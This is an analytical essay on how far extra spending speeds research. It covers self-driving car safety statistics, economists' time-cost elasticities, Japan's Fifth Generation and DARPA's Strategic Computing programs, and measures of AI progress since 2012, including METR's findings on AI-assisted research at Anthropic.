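| Half as many deaths as human drivers | 1.1 billion | 52 years | 5.7 years |
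| 20% fewer deaths than human drivers | 11 billion | 518 years | 57 years |

The rows for one death and for half as many deaths extend RAND's method. The last two rows assume the true death rate is that low and allow a one-in-five chance that the test misses the improvement. The figure for half as many deaths is approximate because it involves so few deaths.

Test miles can be split among cars, so ten times as many cars cover the same distance in a tenth of the time, which is an effort exponent λ of 1. A car that is much safer than human drivers also needs far fewer miles to prove it than one that is only slightly safer.

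Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but it did not meet RAND's benchmark of driving that far without a death. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. Waymo was not at fault, but the benchmark counts deaths regardless of who caused them. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test its effect on deaths separately.

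A software change undermines the count because an older version drove the earlier miles. If Waymo released new software every three months and restarted the count each time, 50 million miles without a death would give only 42% confidence that the new version was no deadlier than a human driver. Reaching 95% within the quarter would take five and a half times as many cars. Injuries are easier to check, since 3.9 million miles without one, about a week of Waymo's driving, are enough for 95% confidence.

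Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases to measure safety, as researchers often do with other safety technology. The pooled record gives a good picture of the average, but it would be slow to show that a new version was worse. To decide whether a release is ready, the company relies on other methods, including simulation. In one study it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can run on many computers at once, but it tests only the situations that engineers have thought of or recorded.

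In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves found that releasing self-driving cars when they are merely better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

### Did money or better machine learning set the pace?

One explanation of this history is that the money brought driverless service years earlier than less funding would have, and that it arrived years later than companies had promised only because their forecasts were wrong. The other explanation is that progress had to wait for better machine learning, especially the deep learning methods that took off after 2012, and for computers fast enough to run them in a car.

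If progress scales with the square root of spending (a λ of 0.5), a tenth of Google's annual budget would have stretched the eleven years from 2009 to 2020 to about 35. Public service would then have started in the mid-2040s. But if the project was mainly waiting for methods that other researchers were developing anyway, the smaller budget might have delayed it by only a few years.

Some evidence suggests that money sped up development. In reports to California, Google's test drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015, and Waymo's about once every 30,000 miles in 2020. The distance doubled roughly every 13 months, which looks more like steady work than a wait for a breakthrough, although companies chose their own test roads and had some freedom in what they reported. Waymo's first public service ran on 2020 computers, so later hardware was not essential. Expansion since then has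 clearly depended on money for cars, depots and maps. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that Waymo added this coverage in five areas within a week in October 2026.

Tesla's experience points more toward computing and methods. In 2016 it said that its new cars had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. It has since told owners of cars with its older HW3 computer that those cars cannot run the software without supervision. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla's driverless mileage grew from 380,000 miles in late July 2026 to a million by early September, as its newer software used roughly ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). But Tesla had also just removed the safety monitors from most of its cars, which by itself turns supervised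 miles into driverless ones.

Cruise started in 2013, four years after Google's project, and began paid driverless rides less than two years after Waymo opened to the public. GM's money may have narrowed the gap, or both companies may have used the same advances in machine learning. Cruise also had a smaller task because it could learn from Google's example.

The industry's total spending may be a poor measure of effort. Much of the money went to companies that closed, and most of it arrived after Waymo had begun. Some engineers from the closed companies moved to surviving firms, but if Waymo would have progressed at nearly the same pace without its rivals, the billions those rivals spent saved little time. The total also leaves out what other companies spent on machine learning for search and image recognition, the results of which carmakers could use without paying for the research.

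The companies' archives could help separate the explanations. Waymo could train its current software on only the driving data it had in 2016 and test it in simulation. If the software did well, the main thing missing in 2016 was better machine learning. Waymo could also train its 2016 software on today's data. If that version did well, what was missing was mostly miles of driving, which money can buy. A third test would give the 2016 software today's computing power.

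One way to test whether money set the pace would be to compare each company's annual spending with the distance its cars drove between failures on similar roads. If it did, companies that spent more should have improved faster than the others over the same period. If they all improved together whenever a new method appeared, regardless of spending, the wait for machine learning mattered more. Public data cannot settle this yet, because companies report failures differently and rarely publish what they spend on development.

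## How much faster more effort makes research: the measured elasticities

Self-driving car companies rarely publish the figures needed to tell how much their spending affected their pace. Economists have studied the effect of effort where records are better. Some have examined how much more it costs to finish a single project sooner. Others have compared the number of researchers in a field with how fast the field advances. The two groups report different quantities, but simple algebra relates them.

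### From cost to speed

In the formula T = K / E^λ, a project of size K takes time T at effort E per year. Solving for effort gives E = (K/T)^(1/λ). Total cost C is effort multiplied by time, so

C = K^(1/λ) × T^(1 − 1/λ)

When λ is below 1, the exponent on T is negative, and cost rises as time falls. Finishing 1% sooner adds about (1/λ − 1)% to the total cost. That percentage is the size of the time-cost elasticity. Writing it as ε,

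λ = 1 / (1 + ε)

| Time-cost elasticity ε | Effort exponent λ | Total cost if the project finishes 10% sooner | Total cost if it finishes in half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the same | the same |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 1.04 times | 1.26 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.11 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.23 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.37 times | 8 times |

It is therefore hard to estimate λ from how costs respond to small changes in the schedule. Finishing 10% sooner costs only 7% more at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 0.75, a difference well within the error of most cost estimates. Finishing in half the time costs 59% more.

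The conversion holds only if K stays the same, which means comparing a project with a faster or slower version of itself.

### Asking the people who ran the projects

One way to keep K fixed is to ask managers what their own project would have cost on a different schedule. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his co-authors did this after complaining that, outside a few areas, economists knew little or nothing about how far extra money could shorten the time to market. *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) presents time-cost curves for 29 product innovations. A companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), examines what made the curves steeper or flatter and how far firms overlapped the stages of each project. It also uses the managers' estimates to calculate each project's most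 profitable duration and compares that with how long the project took.

This method estimates how long the same work would have taken at another pace, which the history of any crash program can't show. But the estimates are for hypothetical projects, and a manager who chose a slow schedule has a reason to exaggerate the cost of a fast one. Planners can also be badly wrong about work they haven't started. Vannevar Bush, for example, estimated that the atomic bomb would cost a fifth of what it finally did.

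Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, estimated similar curves for 20 projects in which companies built factories abroad using American technology, and also found that finishing sooner cost more. The elasticity was higher for large projects, larger firms and technology that nobody had used commercially before. He noticed some similarities with what determines the elasticity for innovations.

A crash program is usually both large and new, so Teece's results suggest its λ will be lower than an ordinary project's. His twenty cases are too few to show which of the three features matters most, since larger firms probably also take on larger projects. Building a factory from an existing design is also very different from doing research.

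### What 4,294 defense projects can't tell us

A much larger set of records comes from the Pentagon. American defense contractors do some research on their own initiative, and the Defense Department reimburses part of the cost as overhead. In 1983 it reimbursed $1.7 billion of the $3.9 billion they spent. In return, the firms describe every project on a standard form, giving its start and end dates and the years of professional work it has taken. Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, analyzed 4,294 completed projects from these forms.

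| Type of project | Number | Typical duration | Professionals working on it, on average | Extra total effort in a project that lasted 1% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 66 | 1.8 years | 0.84 | 1.27% |
| Applied research | 1,070 | 1.6 years | 0.79 | 1.08% |
| Development | 2,598 | 1.4 years | 1.15 | 0.91% |
| Concept studies | 560 | 1.1 years | 1.17 | 0.87% |

Longer projects cost more in these data, whereas in the formula a longer schedule saves money, so the last column can't be used as the formula's time-cost elasticity, although it resembles one. Converting the development figure anyway gives a λ of 11, which would mean that doubling the staff makes a project about 2,000 times faster. The basic research figure gives a λ of about −4, which would mean that extra staff slow the work down.

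These absurd results arise because the projects differ in size. If firms put one person on every project, a project that lasted twice as long would take twice the effort, and the last column would show 1% in every row. The actual figures are close to 1% because the firms staffed large and small projects at about the same level. They don't measure what a second person would have achieved.

The same records do show how much project durations vary, which makes λ hard to measure. For some projects the forms gave both an expected and an actual completion date. After allowing for the average slip, actual durations typically differed from expected ones by a factor of about 1.8 for basic research projects and about 1.6 for development projects. With a λ of 0.5, doubling the staff would shorten a project by a factor of only 1.4, so a researcher would need data on a great many projects to detect the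 effect.

Lichtenberg also found that a development project's chance of finishing in the next few months rose until the project was about a year and a half old, then fell. Projects that have already run long therefore tend to be in trouble, and they keep taking more time and money. This is enough to make fast projects look cheap in a comparison across projects, even if hurrying any one of them would have been expensive.

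### Oil facilities that could have been faster and cheaper

*Time Compression (Dis)Economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) examined 459 oil and gas investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010, and estimated that finishing sooner would have lowered the cost of about 88% of them. The other 12% faced "time compression diseconomies", the extra cost of doing something quickly, which business scholars have generally assumed most projects face. On average, a firm could have saved $6.3 million on a project by going one month faster.

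Companies that want to make money should already have taken savings like these. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida attribute them to inefficiency, and found that firms came closer to an efficient speed if they were larger, spent more on research, had more experienced managers, or worked in richer and more stable countries. Some of the apparent savings may also not be real, if the estimates didn't fully adjust for troubled projects in which the same problems caused both delays and cost overruns.

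The tradeoff between time and cost remains, as Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida point out. The time-cost curve shows the lowest cost of finishing by each date, and most of these firms were spending more than that. Even a well-run project can save money by speeding up if it is slow enough, because some costs recur every month until it ends. Suppose these overheads are $1 million a month and the work itself costs $900 million divided by the number of months, the pattern produced by a λ of 0.5.

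| Months to finish | Overhead ($ millions) | Work ($ millions) | Total ($ millions) | Change in total cost from finishing 1% sooner | λ that the conversion would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 15 | 75 | −0.6% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 65 | +0.4% | 0.72 |
| 15 | 15 | 60 | 75 | +0.6% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 | +0.8% | 0.56 |

The true λ is 0.5 in every row. A sponsor with a slow, 60-month project could halve the time and save $15 million. Halving it again, to 15 months, would cancel that saving, and cutting another five months would cost $25 million more. Nelson's fighter prototypes followed the same pattern.

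An elasticity measured at the ordinary pace of business understates the cost of speeding up a crash program, because the sponsor has usually gone well past the cheapest schedule. Some of a surge's early gains may also come from better management and a shared deadline, which money alone doesn't provide.

### A whole field at once

For a whole field, economists estimate λ from a different equation. Charles Jones proposed it because many earlier models of growth implied that an economy with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast. That prediction didn't fit the record of industrialized countries, as Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. His equation for new ideas is

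Ȧ = δ L^λ A^φ

This is the equation Tadepalli uses, with φ (phi) in place of 1 − β, L for the number of researchers and Ȧ for the yearly improvement in A, the level of technology. A positive φ means that past ideas help researchers find new ones, and a negative φ means that earlier researchers have used up the easy ideas.

The earlier models that Jones criticized in effect set φ to 1, so that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth forever. With φ below 1, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. In the long run, technology grows at λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Population growth ultimately limits n.

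Suppose the goal is a level of technology ten times today's, and δ is 0.1. The table shows how long that takes with a constant number of researchers, and with four times as many if λ is 0.5.

| φ | Time with the normal number of researchers | Time with four times as many | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 years | 11.5 years | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 43 years | 22 years | 22 |
| 0 | 90 years | 45 years | 45 |
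| −1 | 495 years | 248 years | 248 |

φ changes the size of the task enormously, but four times the researchers cut the time in half in every row, so a surge saves the most years where ideas are getting harder to find.

The time halves only if the number of researchers would otherwise have stayed constant. In a growing field, the surge brings forward an effort that the field would have reached later anyway. If the number of researchers grows by 7.5% a year, it grows tenfold in about 32 years without any crash program. A tenfold surge on top of that growth therefore saves at most about 32 years, whatever λ is and however distant the goal. Suppose the goal is 40 years away at the field's normal rate of growth and λ is 0.5. A tenfold surge cuts the wait to between 19 and 20 years. If the goal were 40 years away with a constant number of researchers, the same surge would cut the wait to 13 years.

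### Why the record of a field doesn't reveal λ

The best-known measurements for whole fields come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. In the industries, products and firms it covered, the number of researchers rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Spread over forty years, that increase means each researcher's contribution halved about every ten years. According to the blog Nintil, the economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found a similar result outside the United States in 2020.

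Dividing growth by the number of researchers assumes that λ is 1, meaning that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 3/4 when they allow for duplication. They chose this value rather than estimating it, and they could not have estimated it from the record of steady growth. Over forty years of Moore's law, chip density doubled about twenty times, a roughly million-fold increase, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. Steady growth then requires λ/(1 − φ) to be about 4.8, and every pair of λ and φ with that ratio fits the record equally well.

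| λ | φ that fits the record | Fall in research productivity | Effect of ten times the researchers on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 18-fold | 10 times faster |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 8.7-fold | 5.6 times faster |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 4.2-fold | 3.2 times faster |
| 0 | 1 | none | no effect |

In the last row, chips would have improved at the same pace without any added researchers. That is hard to believe, but it is consistent with the growth figures. Bloom and colleagues can still show that ideas are getting harder to find, because productivity falls at any λ above zero. But anyone planning a surge needs the last column, which depends heavily on whether λ is 0.75 or 0.5.

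These elasticities are hard to measure because the number of researchers and the level of technology both grew steadily over the same decades. Only years when the number of researchers departed from its trend can separate the effect of extra people on the speed of progress from the effect of rising difficulty. Those departures are usually small, and their results may take years to appear.

A commentator on Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* page asked why the study's measure of progress, percentage growth per researcher, should be the benchmark. If we count transistors added instead of doublings, research productivity rose, because each researcher added about 58,000 times as many to a given area of chip at the end of the forty years as at the start.

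Measuring progress in transistors instead of doublings changes φ but not λ, because it multiplies the left side of the equation by a factor that depends only on A. Counting something that doesn't track the goal is a worse problem, because it can bias λ. If two laboratories publish the same discovery, a count of papers includes it twice, which makes λ look closer to 1 than it is.

### Money that follows promise

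Even a departure from the trend is poor evidence if the sponsor made the change in response to the research itself. Suppose λ is 0.5, a discovery makes a field twice as productive, and funders respond by doubling the number of researchers. Progress becomes 2 × 2^0.5 = 2.8 times faster, and an observer who credits all of that to the extra people gets a λ of 1.5. Conversely, if a field becomes half as productive and worried sponsors double the staff, progress slows to 0.71 times its old speed, and the observer gets a λ of −0.5. The same error occurs when managers add people to software projects that are already in trouble.

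The defense records suggest that firms adjust spending as they learn how a project is going. In a model by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro, a firm has to cover a certain distance to win a prize, and extra effort at any one moment brings diminishing returns. The firm should therefore spend more when the project's expected value rises, which usually happens as it nears the end. Lichtenberg tested this on unfinished projects by comparing the effort planned for the next year with the yearly average so far. After he dropped the most extreme tenth of cases, the planned effort was 1.3 times as high on average. Firms' plans exceeded what they later spent by about 14%, which accounts for about half of the increase, but the rest seems real.

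Spending tends to be high just before a project succeeds, partly because success is already near. A study that relates spending to completion will therefore overstate how much the money helped.

### Shocks from outside

Researchers can avoid this problem if money arrives for reasons unrelated to a field's promise, as it did in the quirks of NIH's rules that Azoulay and colleagues used. They estimated that an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more private patents. That isn't yet a λ, because λ compares the results of the last dollar with those of the average dollar:

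λ = (extra results per extra dollar) / (average results per dollar)

If $10 million of NIH money led to 4.6 patents on average, λ would be 0.5. If it led to 3, λ would be 0.77. To estimate λ, we therefore also need an accurate average, which is harder to measure because we have no outside shock from which to infer what the field would have produced without public money.

A λ measured when one research area grows alone would also be too high for a whole field, because a whole field can't draw scientists from its neighbors as easily.

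In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data on NIH's calls for proposals on particular topics to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they work on. Even a small change of topic required a substantial amount of funding. He also found that the extra cost might be worthwhile, because the calls seemed to attract more productive scientists.

Myers's result matters for crash programs because they depend on moving people who already work on something else. If it takes a large grant to get a scientist to change topic slightly, getting thousands of scientists to make a large change will cost far more for each one. The scientists already closest to the goal will probably come first, so λ should fall as the program grows. For a tenfold surge, a λ estimated from small changes in NIH funding is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

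## Two surges in AI spending: the state programs of the 1980s and deep learning since 2012

In the 1980s Japan and the United States ran ten-year AI programs to build machines that could reason. Since about 2012 companies have spent far more on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The goals were similar but the results were very different, so comparing the two periods helps to separate the effect of money from the effect of a field's readiness.

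### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project and set up an institute with Japanese computer makers to run it. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The cost averaged roughly $42 million a year.

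The planners wanted hardware and software for "Knowledge Information Processing", which they expected to be the main use of computers in the 1990s. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist, recalled in his evaluation of the project that they also hoped to answer the charge that Japan only exploited imported ideas. They chose a single approach, logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The project's summary, *Aim of the Project*, treats such inference as the core function of future computers.

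The target was a machine that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. Ordinary workstations managed about 100,000, according to the encyclopedia entry *Fifth Generation Computer*. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would be only 32 times faster after ten years, so most of the thousandfold gain had to come from joining many processors together.

The engineers built such machines, and the fastest reached about 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could guide the design of machines and software at the same time, and for its large gains from parallel processing. Bibel and Shapiro both worked on logic-based computing, so they were probably generous judges. The project failed commercially. Few people wanted to use its computers, and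 its applications did not get much beyond demonstrations.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade, on top of its usual computer research, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding. The planners imagined computers that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a human.

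Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, drew it as a pyramid with research facilities at the base, then chips, new kinds of computer and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Kahn wanted to follow whichever research looked promising, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, needed products and dates that he could sell to Congress. The plan therefore also promised three applications, listed in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology): a robotic vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy.

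DARPA overlapped the stages by working on all the layers at once. The vehicle needed vision software, the software needed faster computers, and the computers needed better chips. If each of the four layers had a 70% chance of being ready when the others needed it, the chance that all four would be ready would be 24%. Apollo's managers also overlapped their work, but Roland and Shiman point out that the parts of a spacecraft were already available or within reach.

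| Part of the program | Result |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition and language processing | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists | Researchers could not combine the various reasoning methods in one general system |
| Computer vision | No method could reliably turn camera data into a coherent picture |
| Robotic vehicle | DARPA canceled it, though Carnegie Mellon University continued the research |
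| Pilot's associate | DARPA canceled it after it had produced some useful parts |
| Naval battle management | The Navy used two of its planning systems |
| Computers with many processors | Worked, but were very hard to program for most uses |

Poor management contributed to the failures. DARPA had six directors and an acting director during the program, and its managers tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the work. Congress also forced budget cuts in 1986 and 1987. But Roland and Shiman doubt that better management would have been enough, because the missing components still had to be invented, which nobody could schedule. By the end of the decade DARPA had dropped machine intelligence and moved to fast computers for science and engineering.

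The money still bought some useful things. One late addition, software for planning the movement of troops and supplies, reportedly helped enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay all the initiative's spending on AI, though nobody has published the accounts behind that claim. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that the results were mixed because many of the goals were premature.

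### What has grown since 2012

The deep learning surge is usually dated to 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest with a neural network called AlexNet. The project cost very little. They trained the network for about six days on two graphics processors made for video games, using 1.2 million labeled photographs.

Until about 2010, training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grew roughly as fast as chips improved. Since then it has grown about fourfold a year in the largest models, and since 2020 about fivefold, according to Globaia, which publishes an online dashboard of AI trends. The total increase since 2020 is more than 10,000-fold. The dashboard also gives a doubling time of nine months, but that would produce only a 250-fold increase in six years, so fivefold annual growth fits the total much better.

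Cheaper chips explain only part of this. If the computing power a dollar buys has doubled every two years, like the number of transistors on a chip, it grew eightfold between 2020 and 2026, and larger budgets account for the remaining factor of 1,250. If chips designed for AI have improved twice as fast, cheaper chips account for a factor of 64 and larger budgets for about 160.

| Computing power per dollar doubles every | Growth from cheaper chips, 2020–2026 | Growth from larger budgets | Share of all doublings due to money |
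|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 times | 1,250 times | 77% |
| 1 year | 64 times | 156 times | 55% |

In both cases money accounts for more than half of the growth. Globaia reports that companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. That is more than a hundred times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in ten years, not adjusted for inflation.

The number of researchers cannot have grown nearly as fast. If there had been 1,000 in 2012 and the number had quadrupled every year, there would have been about 17 billion by 2024. Since about 2025, however, companies have been able to use computing power as something like extra staff. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) doing research and engineering on its main internal platform.

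Revenue growth has also accelerated. According to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

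### How fast AI has improved

Progress in AI is harder to measure than spending. The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each test's difficulty using the results of models that took several tests. The scale is set arbitrarily by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

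According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Some of the record scores show the same change.

| Date | Model | Score | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 122 | – |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 10 |
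| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 15 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 20 |

The first and last scores come from Globaia's copy of the index, and the others come from two Epoch AI tables. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can move old scores by a few points. Its range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4. The jump to 20 points a year could therefore be partly noise.

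METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon grew from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, doubling every six months on average. Since 2023 it has doubled every 129 days. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. If a model has an even chance on each of 31 tasks, luck typically moves its success rate by nine percentage points either way.

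The tasks are also mostly software engineering, where a program can check its own work. METR publishes a second horizon, at which models succeed four times out of five, and it is always much shorter. The shorter horizon is more relevant to anyone deciding how much work to hand over without checking it.

Some statisticians think this growth may already be slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed. Such a curve is hard to rule out because its early part looks like exponential growth. The measured horizons kept rising after the paper appeared in February, but they soon reached the limit of what METR can measure, so they can't show whether growth is slowing.

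Models' scores on some hard tests have also risen quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the best score had risen from 18% to 98.5% by November 2026, according to Globaia. The best score had risen from under 2% to 52% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and from 31% to 83% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test.

These rises look more dramatic than the underlying progress. In the formula that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses for mathematics problems, the chance that a model answers correctly is

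p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Raising p from 5% to 95% takes an increase in ability of 5.9/a, whatever the difficulty. A model that improves at a perfectly steady pace will therefore score near zero for a long time, climb quickly and then level off. Only a shorter climb on a comparable test would show that progress had sped up.

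### Did the surge make progress faster?

If each doubling of effort adds the same number of points to the index, the index rises in a straight line when the inputs multiply by the same factor every year. Only faster growth in the inputs should then make the line steeper. A single tenfold jump in spending would lift the line once and leave its slope unchanged.

From 2020 to 2024, training compute grew fivefold a year, or about 2.3 doublings, while the index rose 8 points a year. If compute were the only cause of that rise, each doubling would have added roughly 3.4 points.

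| Yearly growth in training compute | Doublings a year | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (cheaper chips only) | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 2 | 7 |
| 5 times | 2.3 | 8 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 11 |
| 20 times | 4.3 | 15 |

On this assumption, progress was more than four times as fast with the extra money as it would have been with cheaper chips alone. That is an upper estimate, since researchers also improved their methods. If those improvements would have added 4 of the 8 points anyway, the line would have risen by 4.9 points a year without the extra money, and the money sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

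The same table makes it hard to attribute the steeper line since April 2024 to training compute. Compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about twentyfold a year, and nothing like that happened. The earlier rise from fourfold to fivefold growth should have made the line only 16% steeper, and it came around 2020, about four years before the line steepened.

| When | Inputs | Measured progress |
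|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Training compute starts to grow fourfold a year | – |
| 2020 | Growth rises to fivefold | – |
| April 2024 | Growth still about fivefold | Index line becomes 90% steeper |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases the first reasoning models | Best score rises 14 points a year from here, against 6 for other models |
| October 2024 | – | METR's horizons start to grow 40% faster |
| 2025–2026 | Revenue growth rises from 3.2-fold to 4.7-fold and then eightfold | Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 |

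Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a correct answer. The index line bends five months before the first of these models appeared, but Epoch AI acknowledges that looking for a single bend is crude, because a real acceleration may be gradual.

Epoch AI tested the connection by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checking how well they predicted the rest. Progress sped up on three of its four measures: the index, METR's horizons and a combined score for mathematics. The best fit overall was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast. But none of the eight curves levels off, so the test could not have found the slowdown that Ge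 and colleagues propose.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup companies have not trained their models for. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. AI may have improved more slowly on work that is harder to grade.

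A new method can also steepen the line for a while without a rise in total spending. A company that gives reinforcement learning 1% of its training compute can raise that share tenfold in one year and tenfold again the next. After that, the compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If this explains the faster progress since 2024, the line should eventually return to its earlier slope unless something else speeds up progress.

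The use of AI in research may have sped up progress at Anthropic. On November 5, 2026, METR reported on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate is that progress is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research.

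There are several reasons for caution about the speed-up. Adding other companies' models to the data lowers it to 1.4 times. METR thinks this figure would be more accurate if Anthropic had lagged behind its rivals in 2025, and too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models to the tests. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could show a single jump followed by the old pace, and that the evidence against this reading comes from the unreleased models. Outsiders can't check the unreleased models' scores, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR's team had some disagreements about the findings, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly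 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### Was the moment simply ripe?

Another explanation is that the surge in spending was mostly a result of progress. Graphics processors became cheap, the internet supplied huge collections of text and pictures, and neural networks started to work. Investors then paid for more of what was already succeeding, like the funders in the previous section's example who double a field's staff after a discovery.

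The timing supports this for the start of the surge and for revenue. AlexNet came before the large budgets, and revenue growth sped up after the index did. But revenue naturally lags, because customers pay for models that a company has already built. Investors who expect a model to succeed must pay for its training months or years earlier, so fast revenue growth in 2025 doesn't show that investment followed progress.

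The 1980s support it less than they seem to. Two governments spent heavily before the field was ready and did not get intelligent machines, but they were paying mainly for methods other than neural networks. Japan chose logic programming, and DARPA put much of its hope in expert systems. Neural networks came back into fashion during Strategic Computing, but Roland and Shiman report that they faded again before it ended. The failures therefore show that logic and hand-written rules did not lead to general machine intelligence with the computers of the time, but leave open what the same money would have achieved with neural networks.

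Training AlexNet took very roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. A computer that met Strategic Computing's target of ten billion instructions a second would have needed more than a year and a half to do this, which is too slow for a method that depends on repeated experiments. By 2002, supercomputers had passed a trillion operations a second, and a machine of that speed could in principle have trained AlexNet in about six days. So a rich sponsor might have had the necessary computing power about ten years before 2012, but it would still have lacked the 1.2 million labeled photographs, and few experts would have recommended the experiment.

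Readiness therefore explains much of why deep learning took off around 2012 and not in 1985, but much less of what followed. Training compute doubled about 13 times between 2020 and 2026. Cheaper chips alone would have taken until 2047 to produce that growth if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and until 2033 if it doubles every year.

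## How far more researchers, chips and AI agents speed up AI research

METR guessed that most of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from using AI in its research. A company can also hire more researchers or buy more chips for experiments. How much each helps depends on the effort exponent λ for AI research, whose value economists have mostly had to assume.

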